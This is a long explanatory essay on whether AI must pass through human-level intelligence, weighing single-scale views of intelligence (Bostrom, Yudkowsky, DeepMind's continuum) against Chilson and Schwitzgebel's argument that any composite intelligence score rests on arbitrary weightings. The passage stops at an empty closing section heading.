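# Must AI pass through human-level intelligence? The case against a single intelligence scale

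## What the single-scale picture of intelligence says

Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) often describe it as starting below human intelligence, reaching it and then surpassing it. This description makes sense only if there is a single scale of intelligence, on which any two minds (human, animal or artificial) can be ranked as equal or one as more intelligent than the other. The scale can be rough, and most people who use it would accept leaving close cases undecided.

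Some philosophers raise two easily confused objections to the idea that AI must rise through human-level intelligence on a single scale. They argue that AI could go from well below people to well above them without ever having the human mix of strengths and weaknesses. They also argue, more radically, that nobody can put overall intelligence on one scale without making arbitrary choices. These objections matter for much AI forecasting because a forecast of "human-level AI" has to refer to an identifiable event.

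### From narrow AI to superintelligence

The usual sequence starts with narrow AI, a system that does one kind of task or a small range of them. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026), which rejects the whole sequence, quotes the inventor Ray Kurzweil's description of narrow AI as AI that "performs a useful and specific function that once required human intelligence to perform". Kurzweil added that such systems work "at human levels or better". Narrow AI ranks below a person on the scale because it lacks breadth, even though it can match or exceed people at its own task. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion in 1997, could only play chess.

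Human-level AI, which many writers also call artificial general intelligence, or AGI, comes next. The term is used loosely and can mean a system whose abilities add up to the same total as a person's. It can also mean a system with a person's own pattern of strengths and weaknesses, which is close to what the philosopher Susan Schneider calls strict AGI. Or it can mean a system that meets a stated standard, as in Google DeepMind's 2025 phrase "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks", where "most" allows for some failures. A machine with exactly the human pattern would fit all three descriptions, but a machine without it could still match a person's total or meet DeepMind's standard.

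Superintelligence is at the top of the scale. The statistician I. J. Good gave an early account of it in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), where he imagined a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines than people can, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, takes this passage as the basic argument of the subject. *Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, defines it as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest", and most later writers use this definition.

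Yudkowsky gives a stricter version in *Superintelligent*, grading a machine separately in each domain, from subhuman through par-human (about as good as most people, better in some places and worse in others) to strongly superhuman and optimal. A superintelligence on this account is strongly superhuman in every cognitive domain, or at least optimal where nobody could do better. For example, it plays noughts and crosses perfectly but cannot beat a competent person, because perfect play ends in a draw.

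The single-scale picture also gives progress a direction, and Kurzweil and Bostrom are explicit about it. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) wrote that technology will "match and then vastly exceed" the best of human traits. He predicted that by the end of the 2020s computers would pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation. They would then combine the human gift for recognising patterns with a machine's speed, exact memory and ability to share knowledge. SuperSummary's study guide to the book quotes Kurzweil's claim that a computer at the human level "will necessarily soar past it".

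In 2014, Bostrom charted the rise of machine intelligence and put the best AI "far below the human baseline on any reasonable metric of general intellectual ability". His baseline is a representative adult with the information sources and technical aids of a developed country, such as a search engine, which is a higher bar than a person alone. In the chart, a machine reaches "approximate parity" with that baseline, later matches all of humanity combined, and eventually far exceeds it. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, also describes a "crossover" on the curve, where most of the effort that improves the machine comes from the machine itself. The summary presents the shape of the curve as an example, and probably not a prediction.

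Bostrom put this in more everyday terms in a talk quoted by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, saying that "the train doesn't stop at humanville station." In his account, AI starts at zero on a single scale, reaches the level of a mouse after years of hard work, then a chimpanzee, then a village idiot, and moments later has passed the physicist Ed Witten.

Bostrom accepts that a system's abilities can be uneven. He notes that bats read sonar better than people do and that calculators beat us at arithmetic. He even allows that an intelligence explosion might begin with a system below people in most respects, if it were good at coding and AI research. His argument requires only that we can still meaningfully compare a system's general ability with ours.

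### Linear as a ranking, linear as a speed

Critics often call this the linear model of intelligence. The name is confusing because "linear" is already used in arguments about how fast technology advances. Kurzweil criticizes the "intuitive linear view", the habit of expecting the next fifty years to bring roughly as much change as the last fifty. He thinks technology grows exponentially, and estimates that the twenty-first century will bring about twenty thousand years of progress at the rate of the early 2000s.

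Kurzweil believes that progress is exponential over time, not linear. Yet he also writes of machines "greatly exceeding human intelligence" and of scientists "1,000 times more intelligent" than today's, so he still uses a linear scale of intelligence. The two views are compatible because, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out, the linearity they attack concerns how minds rank, not how fast AI moves up the ranking. An exponential curve plots some quantity against time, and if that quantity is intelligence, then more and less of it must already mean something.

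To say that intelligence grows exponentially, one has to assume that the scale's units are meaningful, as well as its order. Suppose four AI systems appear in four successive years, each more intelligent than the last. If we score them 1, 2, 4 and 8, intelligence is doubling every year, but if we score them 1, 2, 3 and 4, the order is the same and growth is steady.

Bostrom's account of how AI becomes more intelligent makes the same assumption. His formula sets the rate of change in intelligence equal to "optimization power", the effort going into improving the system, divided by "recalcitrance", the difficulty of making it smarter by effort. Doubling the effort at the same recalcitrance makes intelligence grow twice as fast. A rate of change is an amount per unit of time, so the formula makes sense only if intelligence comes in amounts. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter took up this problem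 in his reply to Chalmers, asking what it could mean for intelligence to explode. The assumption that intelligence can be ranked is more basic than the assumption that it comes in units, since units that didn't match the ranking would be useless.

### Profiles, scores and dominance

Before adding up any scores, a tester has an ability profile, which is a list of how well a system does at each kind of task. As an example, we can give a person and a machine made-up marks out of ten for three abilities.

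| | Arithmetic | Proofreading | Finding the way round a strange building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Machine, first version | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Machine, second version | 10 | 6 | 2 |

The person and the first version of the machine tie at arithmetic, and the person is better at the other two abilities. The person therefore dominates the machine, which means being at least as good at every listed ability and better at one or more. The person's weighted total is higher whatever positive weights the abilities get, so nobody has to decide whether proofreading matters more than arithmetic.

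The second version is far better than the person at arithmetic, equal at proofreading and much worse at finding its way around, so neither dominates the other. According to organism.earth's collection of quotations from Good, he saw a similar split between people and the computers of his day, giving computers the advantage "in speed and accuracy for routine calculation" and people the advantage in imagination.

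Dominance is a consistent ordering. If one system dominates a second, and the second dominates a third, the first also dominates the third. But dominance leaves many pairs unranked, whereas a single scale must rank every pair, even if only as a tie.

The usual way to get a verdict is a composite score, one number made from the profile. To make it, someone has to choose which tasks go on the list, in what units to mark them, how much weight each one gets, and by what rule to combine the results. The plainest rule is a weighted average. Write the marks as *a*, *p* and *f* and the weights as *u*, *v* and *w*, and the score is

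(*ua* + *vp* + *wf*) / (*u* + *v* + *w*).

With equal weights, the person scores (4 + 6 + 8) / 3 = 6 and the second machine scores (10 + 6 + 2) / 3 = 6. The machine has reached overall parity because its composite score equals the person's, even though their profiles are very different.

Other choices break the tie:

| Rule | Person | Machine, second version |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 6 | 6 |
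| Arithmetic counts double | 5.5 | 7 |
| Finding the way counts double | 6.5 | 5 |
| Weakest ability only | 4 | 2 |

The profiles are the same in every row. That by itself doesn't refute the single scale. A defender of the scale can reply that some of these rules measure intelligence better than others, and that the good rules would mostly agree given a long and sensible list of tasks. Bostrom's phrase "any reasonable metric" relies on a similar assumption, at least for the gap he saw in 2014. A critic will answer that the result depends on which metrics one counts as reasonable.

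These terms also show which parts of the usual sequence depend on a composite score. Yudkowsky's superintelligence barely depends on one, because a machine that beats every person in every domain, except for ties where both play perfectly, comes very close to dominating them. Bostrom's "virtually all domains" is looser, since it allows a few where people stay ahead, and somebody has to judge that those few don't count for much. At the other end, a machine that a person dominates is below that person on any weighting. The composite score is indispensable in the middle, where each side is better at something and the claim is that they are level overall.

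### Two questions

There are two separate disputes. One, about the human pattern, is whether AI must at some point have roughly the abilities and deficits that people have as it moves from below them to above them. The other, about the scale, is whether there is a single ordering on which AI could pass a human mark.

Suppose that intelligence can be measured on a single scale, and that the equal-weight average from the example is the right measure. If a third version of the machine has marks of 10, 9 and 9, the machine's average rises from about 2.7 to 6 to about 9.3 across the three versions. The person's average is 6, so the machine starts below the person, draws level and ends well above, with the third version scoring higher than the person on every mark. But no version has marks that resemble the person's 4, 6 and 8. The second version, which matches the person's average, is superb at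 arithmetic and hopeless in an unfamiliar building. AI could therefore pass through the human level on a single scale without ever having a human pattern of abilities.

A different machine might have gone from 2, 3 and 4 to 4, 6 and 8, matching the person in each ability, and then upward. This route also fits the scale, because a machine at parity only needs the same total as the person, whatever mix of abilities makes it up.

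Rejecting the single scale also doesn't settle whether AI will pass through a human pattern of abilities. We can check whether a machine has a human profile by comparing the two lists entry by entry, without weighting the entries. Someone could therefore reject every composite score as arbitrary and still expect AI to pass through a human pattern, for example because they expect the first really capable systems to be emulations of human brains.

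Bostrom's chart depends on a single scale of intelligence, but it doesn't require any machine to resemble a person. Kurzweil's timetable includes a stage at which computers pass for people in conversation before surpassing them, which is much closer to a human pattern of abilities. But he offers this as a forecast of what engineers will build and doesn't argue that machines must pass through that stage to surpass people.

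## The case for ranking minds on one scale

Defenders of the single scale hold one of two views. On the strict view, minds fall into a real order, even if nobody can measure it precisely, and that order helps predict what AI will do. On the approximate view, intelligence has many parts that don't add up to one quantity, but rough rankings are still true, just as an elephant is larger than a dog even though "large" can mean tall, heavy or bulky. The strict view supports bolder predictions but is harder to defend. Yudkowsky, who drew the best-known version of the scale, has argued for each view at different times.

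### From the mouse to Einstein

People mostly deal with other people, so they tend to picture intelligence as running from a "village idiot" up to Einstein. Yudkowsky calls this parochial in his 2008 essay *My Childhood Role Model*. He draws a longer line with a mouse, a chimpanzee, and then the village idiot and Einstein side by side near the left end, and a long empty stretch to the right of Einstein.

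His reason is that the idiot and Einstein have the same brain parts, including a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and perhaps only minor genetic differences separate them. The distance in "brain design" between the idiot and a chimpanzee is far greater. He adds that a chimpanzee couldn't tell the idiot from Einstein. When the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the drawing at a conference in 2006, he objected that Einstein should be "way off on the right". Yudkowsky thought of that end as the place for something like a "Jupiter Brain", a computer the size of a planet.

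*Plenty of Room Above Us*, a chapter of an online book from Intelligence Explosion, defends the same view on physical grounds. It defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", or roughly, skill at reaching goals in many settings without wasting resources. Evolution set the human level of this skill under constraints that have little to do with intelligence. Nerve fibres carry signals at 75 metres per second at most, about four million times slower than a machine can, and a baby's skull has to fit through the birth canal. Computers have neither constraint, so there is no reason to expect AI to stop at the human level. The chapter quotes the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who thought "Yes, but only briefly" was the best answer to whether computers will ever be as smart as humans.

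On his blog Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander explains how the spacing of minds on the scale would affect when AI reaches each level. Someone who assumes the steps are evenly spaced might expect AI to reach the level of a mouse in 2020, a chimpanzee in 2030, an ordinary adult in 2040 and Einstein in 2050. But if the last gap is trivial compared with the others, AI could match the ordinary adult on 1 January 2040 and Einstein on 2 January. People would then have almost no time to get used to machines of about their own ability.

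Alexander at first found this convincing, partly because of the board game Go. In 1997 the best Go program won a prize for beating an eleven-year-old who had given it a large head start. As late as September 2015, no program had beaten a professional in a fair game. Six months later, one beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one.

The prediction needs much more than an ordering of minds, though. It assumes that the idiot and Einstein are close in brain design, that this makes them close in intelligence, and that AI developers will therefore need little time to get from one to the other. All three assumptions are about distances, which a ranking doesn't measure. Comparing gaps requires what *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* calls an interval scale, on which equal steps stand for equal amounts.

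In an example from Alexander, the choice between dividing and subtracting scores determines which gap between species is larger. Biologists use the encephalization quotient, which measures brain size relative to body size, as a crude guide to a species' intelligence. Mice score 0.5, chimpanzees 2.5 and humans 7.5. The chimpanzee's score is five times the mouse's, and the human's is three times the chimpanzee's, so the gap between mouse and chimpanzee is larger if we divide. It is smaller if we subtract, because the differences are 2 and 5. The order of the three species is the same either way.

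Brain anatomy doesn't settle how far apart these minds are either. A commenter on Overcoming Bias, the blog where Yudkowsky's essay first appeared, pointed out that a mouse also has a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum. The commenter meant this to support Yudkowsky, since it makes all brains on Earth look alike compared with what is possible. But because the idiot shares these parts with both Einstein and the mouse, they can't show that he is closer to Einstein.

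### Rocket cars

The best-known objection to the prediction comes from Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a project that researches the future of AI. In *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, Grace (2015) accepts that human brains are very similar but denies that this shows how hard it is to design a better one. The smartest people may just have better-working copies of the same brain design that the slowest people have.

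Grace asks us to imagine a yard full of rocket cars that look almost the same. Some can do several hundred miles an hour and others barely move. You are building your own car, which is still slower than any car there. Since the cars in the yard are so alike, you conclude that once yours can do two miles an hour, it will soon be as fast as the best of them.

A small physical difference between a slow person and a genius doesn't mean that AI developers have only a small problem to solve between the two levels. The slow person is like a rocket car with a broken fuel tank, which somebody can fix in an afternoon because it already contains nearly all the design work that a fast car needs. AI developers may be starting with something more like an ordinary car, which contains none of that work and might take two centuries to improve to the same speed.

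Grace also notes that a dead person's brain closely resembles a living one. AI surpassed the abilities of dead people long ago, and nobody took this as a sign that it was about to surpass those of living people. One reader objected that a dead brain lacks electrical activity, which is what matters most. Grace agreed and said this was her point, that brains can look alike and still differ in important ways.

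Her third argument is about why people differ in intelligence. Every generation brings new harmful mutations, and natural selection gradually removes them. If these mutations cause much of the variation in intelligence, then the amount of variation depends on the balance between the two processes. We would then see a wide range of human ability whether brains were easy or nearly impossible to improve. Grace isn't certain that mutations are the main cause, but she argues that this is likely enough to weaken any conclusion about AI.

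The reader who objected to the dead-brain comparison also asked whether computers might quickly become better copies of a design that already exists. Grace thought this unlikely, because the best AI at any time is by definition the best that anyone has designed, and it would be odd for developers to have an excellent design but only broken copies of it. But this could happen if, for example, a well-designed system performed badly because its developers had trained it with too little computing power or data. They could then improve it a great deal by supplying more.

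The historical record Alexander takes from Grace's research also counts against a quick crossing of the human range. Chess programs took about fifty years to go from beating the worst human players to beating the best, and Go programs also improved gradually until a final jump. To explain this, Alexander imagines a "Zoological IQ" on which a mouse scores 10, a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. This scale keeps Yudkowsky's order but puts three-quarters of its length between the village idiot and Einstein, as Hofstadter wanted. Alexander compares it with body size, where most of the variation among animals is between different whales.

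Alexander also considers an explanation that doesn't need a wide human range. Self-driving cars already had faster reflexes than people and didn't get lost, but they coped badly with ice or with animals running into the road. A machine like this could spend years near the human average while being far above or below human level at almost every individual skill. He found it surprising that such averages land in the human range so often. Some of his readers thought this was because people only hold contests that either side might win, so they don't race computers at filling in spreadsheets.

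*Intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data*, a LessWrong post that uses data up to 2026, tries to define units for the scale. It measures intelligence by the logarithm of effective training compute, the computation used to train a system, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. Each tenfold increase in effective compute therefore adds the same amount of intelligence. The argument is that as compute grows, a system's success rate on a given test rises along a symmetrical S-shaped curve. Psychologists find similar curves when they plot people's success on a single IQ question against their IQ.

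The post's guess is that each tenfold increase in effective compute adds about 50 IQ points, though the figure could be anywhere from 25 to 100. It also estimates that effective compute grows about tenfold each year. Almost everyone's IQ is within 45 points of the average, so at that rate AI would cross the 90-point human range in a little under two years. IQ tests of AI models have shown slower gains of 15 to 20 points a year, and at that pace the crossing would take about five or six years. The post argues that these tests underestimate progress because an AI's uneven abilities lower its total score.

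These units have two problems. First, the exchange rate applies to an imaginary AI with a human mix of skills, which nobody knows how to train. Second, as a commenter noted, people design AI tests to be hard but not impossible for current systems, and they stop releasing tests that systems have already mastered. The curves might therefore look much the same no matter how quickly AI was improving.

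Yudkowsky has since accepted that he was wrong about how long AI would take to get from seeming like a village idiot to seeming like Einstein, but he still claims that there is a great deal of room above Einstein. Grace's objection removes the reason for thinking that the human part of his line must be short, but it doesn't threaten the order of the four minds on the line or his claim about the room above Einstein.

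### A continuum with a theoretical top

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) give a more formal version of the strict view in *From AGI to ASI*. They describe a "continuum of machine intelligence" with three landmarks. The lowest is AGI, which they define as a system about as intelligent as one person, or more concretely as one that matches the median person on most cognitive tasks.

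The next is artificial superintelligence, or ASI, which outperforms large groups of human experts at virtually everything. To show how high this bar is, they imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years with 2010 technology. An ASI would reliably do better, and perhaps ten times faster. Universal AI, at the far end, is a mathematically defined agent that no computer could run but that better and better systems could approximate.

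The continuum comes from the Legg-Hutter score, which is an agent's average performance over all tasks that a computer could specify, with simpler tasks counting for more. Because the score gives every agent a number, it can rank any two agents, which makes it a single scale in the strictest sense. Genewein and colleagues say they don't mean to use it literally, since nobody can compute it. They use it to justify fairly loose definitions. If intelligence is continuous, they don't need an exact threshold for AGI, as long as ASI is far beyond it.

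They also accept that real systems may have uneven abilities compared with people, and they expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks. Universal AI has the highest possible average performance, but a more specialized system can still beat it at a particular set of tasks. So a system further along this continuum isn't necessarily better at every task than one further back. When two systems have different strengths, their order depends on how the average weights the tasks.

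The landmarks depend on the score much less than the continuum does. Someone who thought the Legg-Hutter score was meaningless could still check whether a system matched the median person on most tasks from an agreed list, and could recognize a system that beat whole research fields at virtually everything. But they couldn't say how far a system had moved from the first landmark toward the second if it had improved at some tasks and got worse at others.

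### Larger than a person

The approximate view doesn't require any such number. On the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares answer "No" to the question *Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?* They agree with critics such as the computer scientist Ernest Davis that intelligence isn't one quantity that grows as developers put in more research. They also accept that progress can run into bottlenecks, and that more intelligence may not always bring more power.

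But they argue that none of this protects us from being outclassed. Animal intelligence isn't a single quantity either, yet there is a "clear and qualitative gap" between humans and chimpanzees. Humans have reached the moon despite their many mental limitations. An artificial superintelligence could have limitations too and still be as far ahead of us as we are of chimpanzees.

The comparison with chimpanzees is a good counterexample to the view that, because intelligence has many dimensions, no mind can be far superior to another. It doesn't help us rank minds that are closer together, and the authors don't say that it does.

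*On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (2017), a satirical paper by Ben Garfinkel and others, makes the same point by applying the critics' reasoning to size. It claims to prove in seven ways that machines can never be larger than humans. One of the seven arguments is that "human-level largeness" has no clear meaning, because it could refer to height, weight or volume, people differ in all of these, and there are infinitely many other ways to measure size. On this reasoning, any future machine will be larger than people in some ways and smaller in others, just as machines are today.

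The premises about measurement are true, or nearly true, but the conclusion is absurd. A container ship is larger than a person whether we compare height, weight or volume. The argument wrongly assumes that different ways of measuring something must give different rankings.

Daniel Reeves had argued, like Yudkowsky, that human intelligence covers only a narrow band and that AI might jump over it. Some readers objected that AI was already far above people at chess and arithmetic but far below them at being a useful employee, so there was no single level for it to jump from. Reeves replied in *Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?*, a 2025 issue of his newsletter AGI Friday, by quoting the satirical paper's joke. He then proposed defining AGI as the point when we can no longer find any way in which AI is less capable than humans. That point might be hard to identify, he wrote,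 but so is the exact day when a growing child becomes smarter than a chimpanzee.

Reeves's definition doesn't need a single scale, because an AI with no remaining weakness would match or dominate people. But it is very demanding, as he noticed himself. Adult humans aren't better than chimpanzees at everything, so by the same test we haven't overtaken them.

Reeves replied that this doesn't matter. People can irrigate deserts, eradicate diseases and drive a car on the moon, and chimpanzees survive because we let them. He worries about AI gaining that kind of ability. He may well be right to worry about this, but he is comparing power over the world, which we can do without first deciding who is more intelligent.

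One commenter doubted that the point Reeves described would ever arrive. The commenter expected AI to keep doing some things that look incredibly dumb to us and really are bad for it, however skilled it becomes. The commenter still thought AI could threaten human survival, but in a stranger way than most people imagine.

### Ahead on some tasks and behind on others

Size is unusually easy to compare. A box's volume is its length times its width times its height, so nobody has to decide how much each one matters. When two things have the same shape and are made of the same material, every measure of size puts them in the same order. If one steel ball is wider than another, it also has more surface, takes up more space and weighs more.

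The measures give different rankings when objects differ in shape and material. A hot-air balloon takes up far more space than a loaded lorry but weighs much less. Most people would call the balloon larger because they usually have volume in mind, but an engineer working out what a bridge can carry would ask about weight. The satire works because its readers think of ships and elephants, and it would be less funny if they thought of balloons and lorries.

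The made-up marks from the previous section show where the same thing happens with abilities. The person scored 4 for arithmetic, 6 for proofreading and 8 for finding the way around an unfamiliar building. The table compares the person with three machines, one of which is new.

| Machine | Marks | Lead over the person | When the person's weighted average is higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third version | 10, 9, 9 | +6, +3, +1 | Never |
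| Third version with a weak spot | 10, 9, 7 | +6, +3, −1 | When finding the way counts more than nine times as much as each of the others |
| Second version | 10, 6, 2 | +6, 0, −6 | When finding the way counts more than arithmetic |

The third version dominates the person, so the weights make no difference. The machine with a weak spot doesn't dominate, but a person scores higher overall only if the weights are very lopsided. (With weights of 1, 1 and *w*, the machine's total lead is 6 + 3 − *w*, which is negative only if *w* is more than 9.) The approximate view works well here because almost any weights would rank the machine higher, so we can call it better overall without agreeing on them.

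Humans probably rank above chimpanzees on any reasonable list of abilities. The ranking does depend on the list, and someone could help the chimpanzee by including a dozen separate skills for moving through trees. But the list would have to be very strange to cancel out language, mathematics and engineering.

The second version, however, ties with the person when arithmetic and navigation count equally, so its rank depends on which matters more. An accountant and a courier could reasonably disagree about that. There is no right answer for better tests to find unless one of them can show that the other has the wrong idea of intelligence.

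This also affects Reeves's comparison with a child. He treats the day when the child overtakes the chimpanzee as a real date that is hard to identify. But a child might overtake the chimpanzee at talking years before overtaking it at finding food. There would then be several dates, each easy enough to identify, and we would have to choose which one to call the day the child became smarter.

People disagreed about this middle stretch in a LessWrong discussion. Expertium (2025), a pseudonymous writer, started it with the post *Let's stop making "Intelligence scale" graphs with humans and AI*. Expertium had asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for a text of exactly 269 words and received 401. The same model could write computer code and speak dozens of languages, and could probably beat Expertium at guessing where a photograph was taken. Expertium couldn't imagine a human who grew up with such a mix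 of abilities, and concluded that people and AI don't belong on the same one-dimensional scale.

Several replies questioned the example. Roger Dearnaley pointed out that language models process text as tokens, chunks that don't correspond neatly to words, and that few people could improvise a speech of exactly 269 words either. A commenter called sam b tried the task on OpenAI's o3 model, which got it right. Another, bhauth, objected to treating AI as one thing, since a chatbot that is bad at predicting what a program will do can run it instead.

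These replies show that particular failures are weak evidence, because a newer model or an added tool may soon remove them. Expertium accepted that a new model might well do better at the word count, but said the real point was that AI could be as good as an expert at one task and useless at another.

Raphael Roche didn't think that intelligence fits on a simple curve for AI or for animals. He wrote that a chimpanzee would probably beat an athletic human at choosing a route through the branches, and that bees can reportedly count to four or five, which some mammals can't.

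Richard Kennaway asked how long it would be before AI was "out of sight of expert humans" at one task and "merely far above them" at another. His question shows that a system can be much further ahead of us at some tasks than at others and still be better at all of them. Uneven abilities prevent a ranking only when some of them are below ours.

The strongest defence of the graphs came from sam b, who asked whether a single line would at least describe the overall trend if AI broadly surpassed people in a short time. Expertium thought it would still be a bad description. sam b agreed that one number is not very useful for understanding current models, but expected AI to go from worse than humans at almost everything to better at almost everything in less than five years. If so, a single line would show the overall change reasonably well.

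The two of them agree about more than this suggests. Before the change, people are better than AI at almost everything, and afterward AI is better at almost everything, so nearly any weights would rank them correctly in both periods. During the change, the ranking depends on the weights, and sam b defends the graph by betting that this period will be short. That may be right, but we still wouldn't know where to put AI on the line in the meantime.

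Genewein and colleagues place current AI in this middle period, describing it as already superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough. Steven Byrnes, who brought up the satirical paper in the LessWrong discussion, thought intelligence graphs can still teach people something useful. He made an exception for the "you are here" dot that the blogger Tim Urban had recently added to one. Placing that dot today requires first deciding how much each ability counts.

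## The case that no such scale exists

Chilson and Schwitzgebel, philosophers at the University of California, Riverside, argue that no way of weighting abilities is correct, so research cannot discover where AI belongs on a single scale of intelligence. If one weighting were correct, placing AI on the scale would be a hard technical problem that better research might solve.

They argue against a ladder of intelligence that most people would accept without much thought. In a 2026 blog post condensing their paper, they describe it as running from nematodes (tiny worms) up through frogs, cats and apes to humans.

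### The argument step by step

1. Intelligence is the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. The wider the range of goals and environments, the more general the intelligence.
2. There are very many possible goals and environments, and a system can do well with some and badly with others.
3. No list of these goals and environments is the correct one, and neither is any set of weights for them.
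4. A single score for general intelligence needs both a list and a set of weights.
5. Any such score is therefore one arbitrary composite among many.

Defenders of the scale can hardly object to the definition, because many of them use a similar one. The Legg-Hutter score behind Google DeepMind's "continuum of machine intelligence" is also an average of how well a system does across many tasks. The two sides disagree about step 3, because that score gives simpler tasks more weight and Chilson and Schwitzgebel don't think any one weighting is better justified than the others.

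The second step seems more obvious for machines than for people, who tend to think they can take on any task. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that almost all our plans would fail in the deep sea, in interstellar space or at the centre of a star. We also can't detect electrical fields in water or work out a hundred digits of pi in our heads. Calling a language model stupid because its server can't run in a desert with no power would be as unfair as a dolphin blaming us for doing badly in the sea.

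Some of these examples are about survival more than intelligence. A person at the centre of a star fails because of the heat, however clever they are, so a tester could reasonably leave such places off the list. But the tester would still have to decide how to divide up the many tasks that do require intelligence.

A tester could list driving, for instance, as one task or as three: parking, overtaking and reading road signs. If every task counts equally, splitting driving into three makes it count three times as much. Writing the list therefore sets weights, even if the tester refuses to choose any.

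Knowledge and learning pose a similar difficulty. Psychologists distinguish crystallized intelligence, the knowledge and skills a person has built up, from fluid intelligence, the capacity to reason flexibly about new problems. A system could know a lot but learn slowly, or know little but learn fast. Chilson and Schwitzgebel see no principled way to decide how much of one makes up for a lack of the other.

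### What counts as human level

Chilson and Schwitzgebel also call human-level intelligence a "shifting, vague, and arguably unprincipled standard".

The standard for human-level intelligence shifts because people change the test when machines pass it. Mastery of chess once seemed to be a peak of human intellect, but after machines achieved it, people decided it wasn't enough. The computer scientist John McCarthy supposedly joked that "as soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore".

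Changing the test isn't necessarily cheating, though. Deep Blue showed that a machine could play great chess without being broadly intelligent, so it made sense to look for a better test. Doctors also replace their tests for a disease without supposing that the disease has changed. But the history does show that nobody had a settled standard to begin with, which makes it hard to say whether an old forecast of human-level AI has come true.

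The vagueness objection is stronger. Chilson and Schwitzgebel imagine someone trying to remove the vagueness by building a proper measure, Model X, which sorts cognitive tasks into types, gives each type a weight, and combines a system's results on all of them into one score. The formula might even lower the score when a system is very bad at something important, so that brilliance at one task can't hide the weakness. If Model X gives some system an intelligence of 3.56, they say, there will always be a Model Y that is about as plausible and gives a very different result.

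Two published comparisons of AI with people seem to reach opposite conclusions. Bostrom wrote in 2014 that the best AI was far below people on any reasonable metric of general intellectual ability. *Human ≠ AGI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) argued that a single agent combining the abilities of existing programs would outperform any person, averaged over all possible problems, and that this might have been true for a number of years. Yampolskiy admitted that the result was "somewhat controversial". His agent was hypothetical, while Bostrom was describing existing AI. But much of the gap between their conclusions comes from what they average over, because Yampolskiy counts a vast number of problems that no human could attempt.

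The human standard for AGI is arguably unprincipled because it takes one species as the model. Apes presumably have general intelligence too, even without human skills such as spelling, so Chilson and Schwitzgebel ask why apes aren't the standard. A standard modelled on people will favour what we happen to be good at. We pick up language easily, but we are poor at logical reasoning about abstract propositions, have very little working memory, read slowly and soon forget what we learn.

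An intelligence scale can be anthropocentric in its landmark or in its choice of tasks. Using people as a landmark is harmless. The Celsius scale uses the freezing point of water as its zero, and this doesn't make temperature a fact about water. The choice of tasks does threaten the scale, because if the list contains only things that people do and care about, a machine or an animal with other talents will get no credit for them, which may change its place in the ranking.

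### Whether general intelligence is one thing

A single intelligence scale could still be justified if researchers discovered that one capacity lay behind success at all sorts of tasks. They could then try to measure that capacity, and their choice of tasks would matter much less.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that a single scale of intelligence exists. They draw on the psychologist Howard Gardner, who argued that people are predisposed to perform a number of specific operations rather than having flexible, all-purpose machinery for processing information. Their own main example is vision. Attempts to make computers work out the shapes and positions of objects in a cluttered room have shown that the task is extremely complicated, but there is no clear reason to think that it belongs to the same capacity as solving verbal puzzles. Excluding vision from general intelligence would leave out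 much of what people's minds do and much of what AI researchers have worked on. But if we include it, along with grasping objects and responding to emotions, we may just be giving one name to a collection of different things.

IQ tests don't settle the matter, because language models can already score above the human average on them, and hardly anyone thinks this alone makes a model as intelligent as a person. People who do well on the tests may also do well at other things, but the same needn't be true of a machine. The AI researcher François Chollet, whom Yampolskiy quotes at length, adds that intelligence tests contain only tasks that people can do, since it would be pointless to set any others. The tests may show how human abilities are related, but they were never designed to measure other kinds of mind.

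This part of the argument depends on an empirical question, which is how strongly different abilities correlate. Chilson and Schwitzgebel say that a single scale loses a huge amount of information "to the extent correlations among different dimensions are weak". If systems that do better at one task nearly always do better at the rest, one number loses little, and Model X and Model Y will usually put systems in the same order. In that case, steps 1 to 5 could all be true and have hardly any practical effect.

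### Familiar and strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel propose asking how much a mind resembles ours instead of where it ranks on a single scale. They call intelligence "familiar" if it works like typical human intelligence and "strange" if it doesn't. They admit that these terms put humans at the centre, and prefer saying so to hiding it behind a measure that looks objective.

A mind is outwardly familiar if it behaves as we do on tasks that call for intelligence, and inwardly familiar if it does so by the same mental processes. The Turing test checks only for outward familiarity in conversation, so a machine could pass it while working nothing like a brain.

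"We" can also mean different groups. A typical college student finds a roommate's mind more familiar than that of someone who can name the day of the week for any date in the past century. Dogs are more familiar to us than octopuses are, but octopuses, like us, have to find food, find a mate and move around in the natural world. AI has a different physical basis, didn't evolve under the pressures that shaped animals, and gets its goals from its makers. Chilson and Schwitzgebel therefore call it the strangest intelligence we have met so far.

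They expect strange minds to have strange patterns of ability. Like Schneider's savant systems, such minds would have superhuman skill at some tasks but make mistakes at others that few people would make. They doubt that AI will ever be better than us at virtually everything. They think we will probably stay ahead in some things as long as AI is built differently from us.

However, strangeness alone doesn't count against a single scale. A pocket calculator works nothing like a person, but we can still say that a person has broader abilities. An alien might have a mind unlike any on Earth and still be better than us at everything. Strangeness is mainly a reason to doubt that AI will pass through a human pattern of abilities. The case against the scale has to rest on the lack of weights for combining different abilities into one score.

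### Kelly's missing ladder

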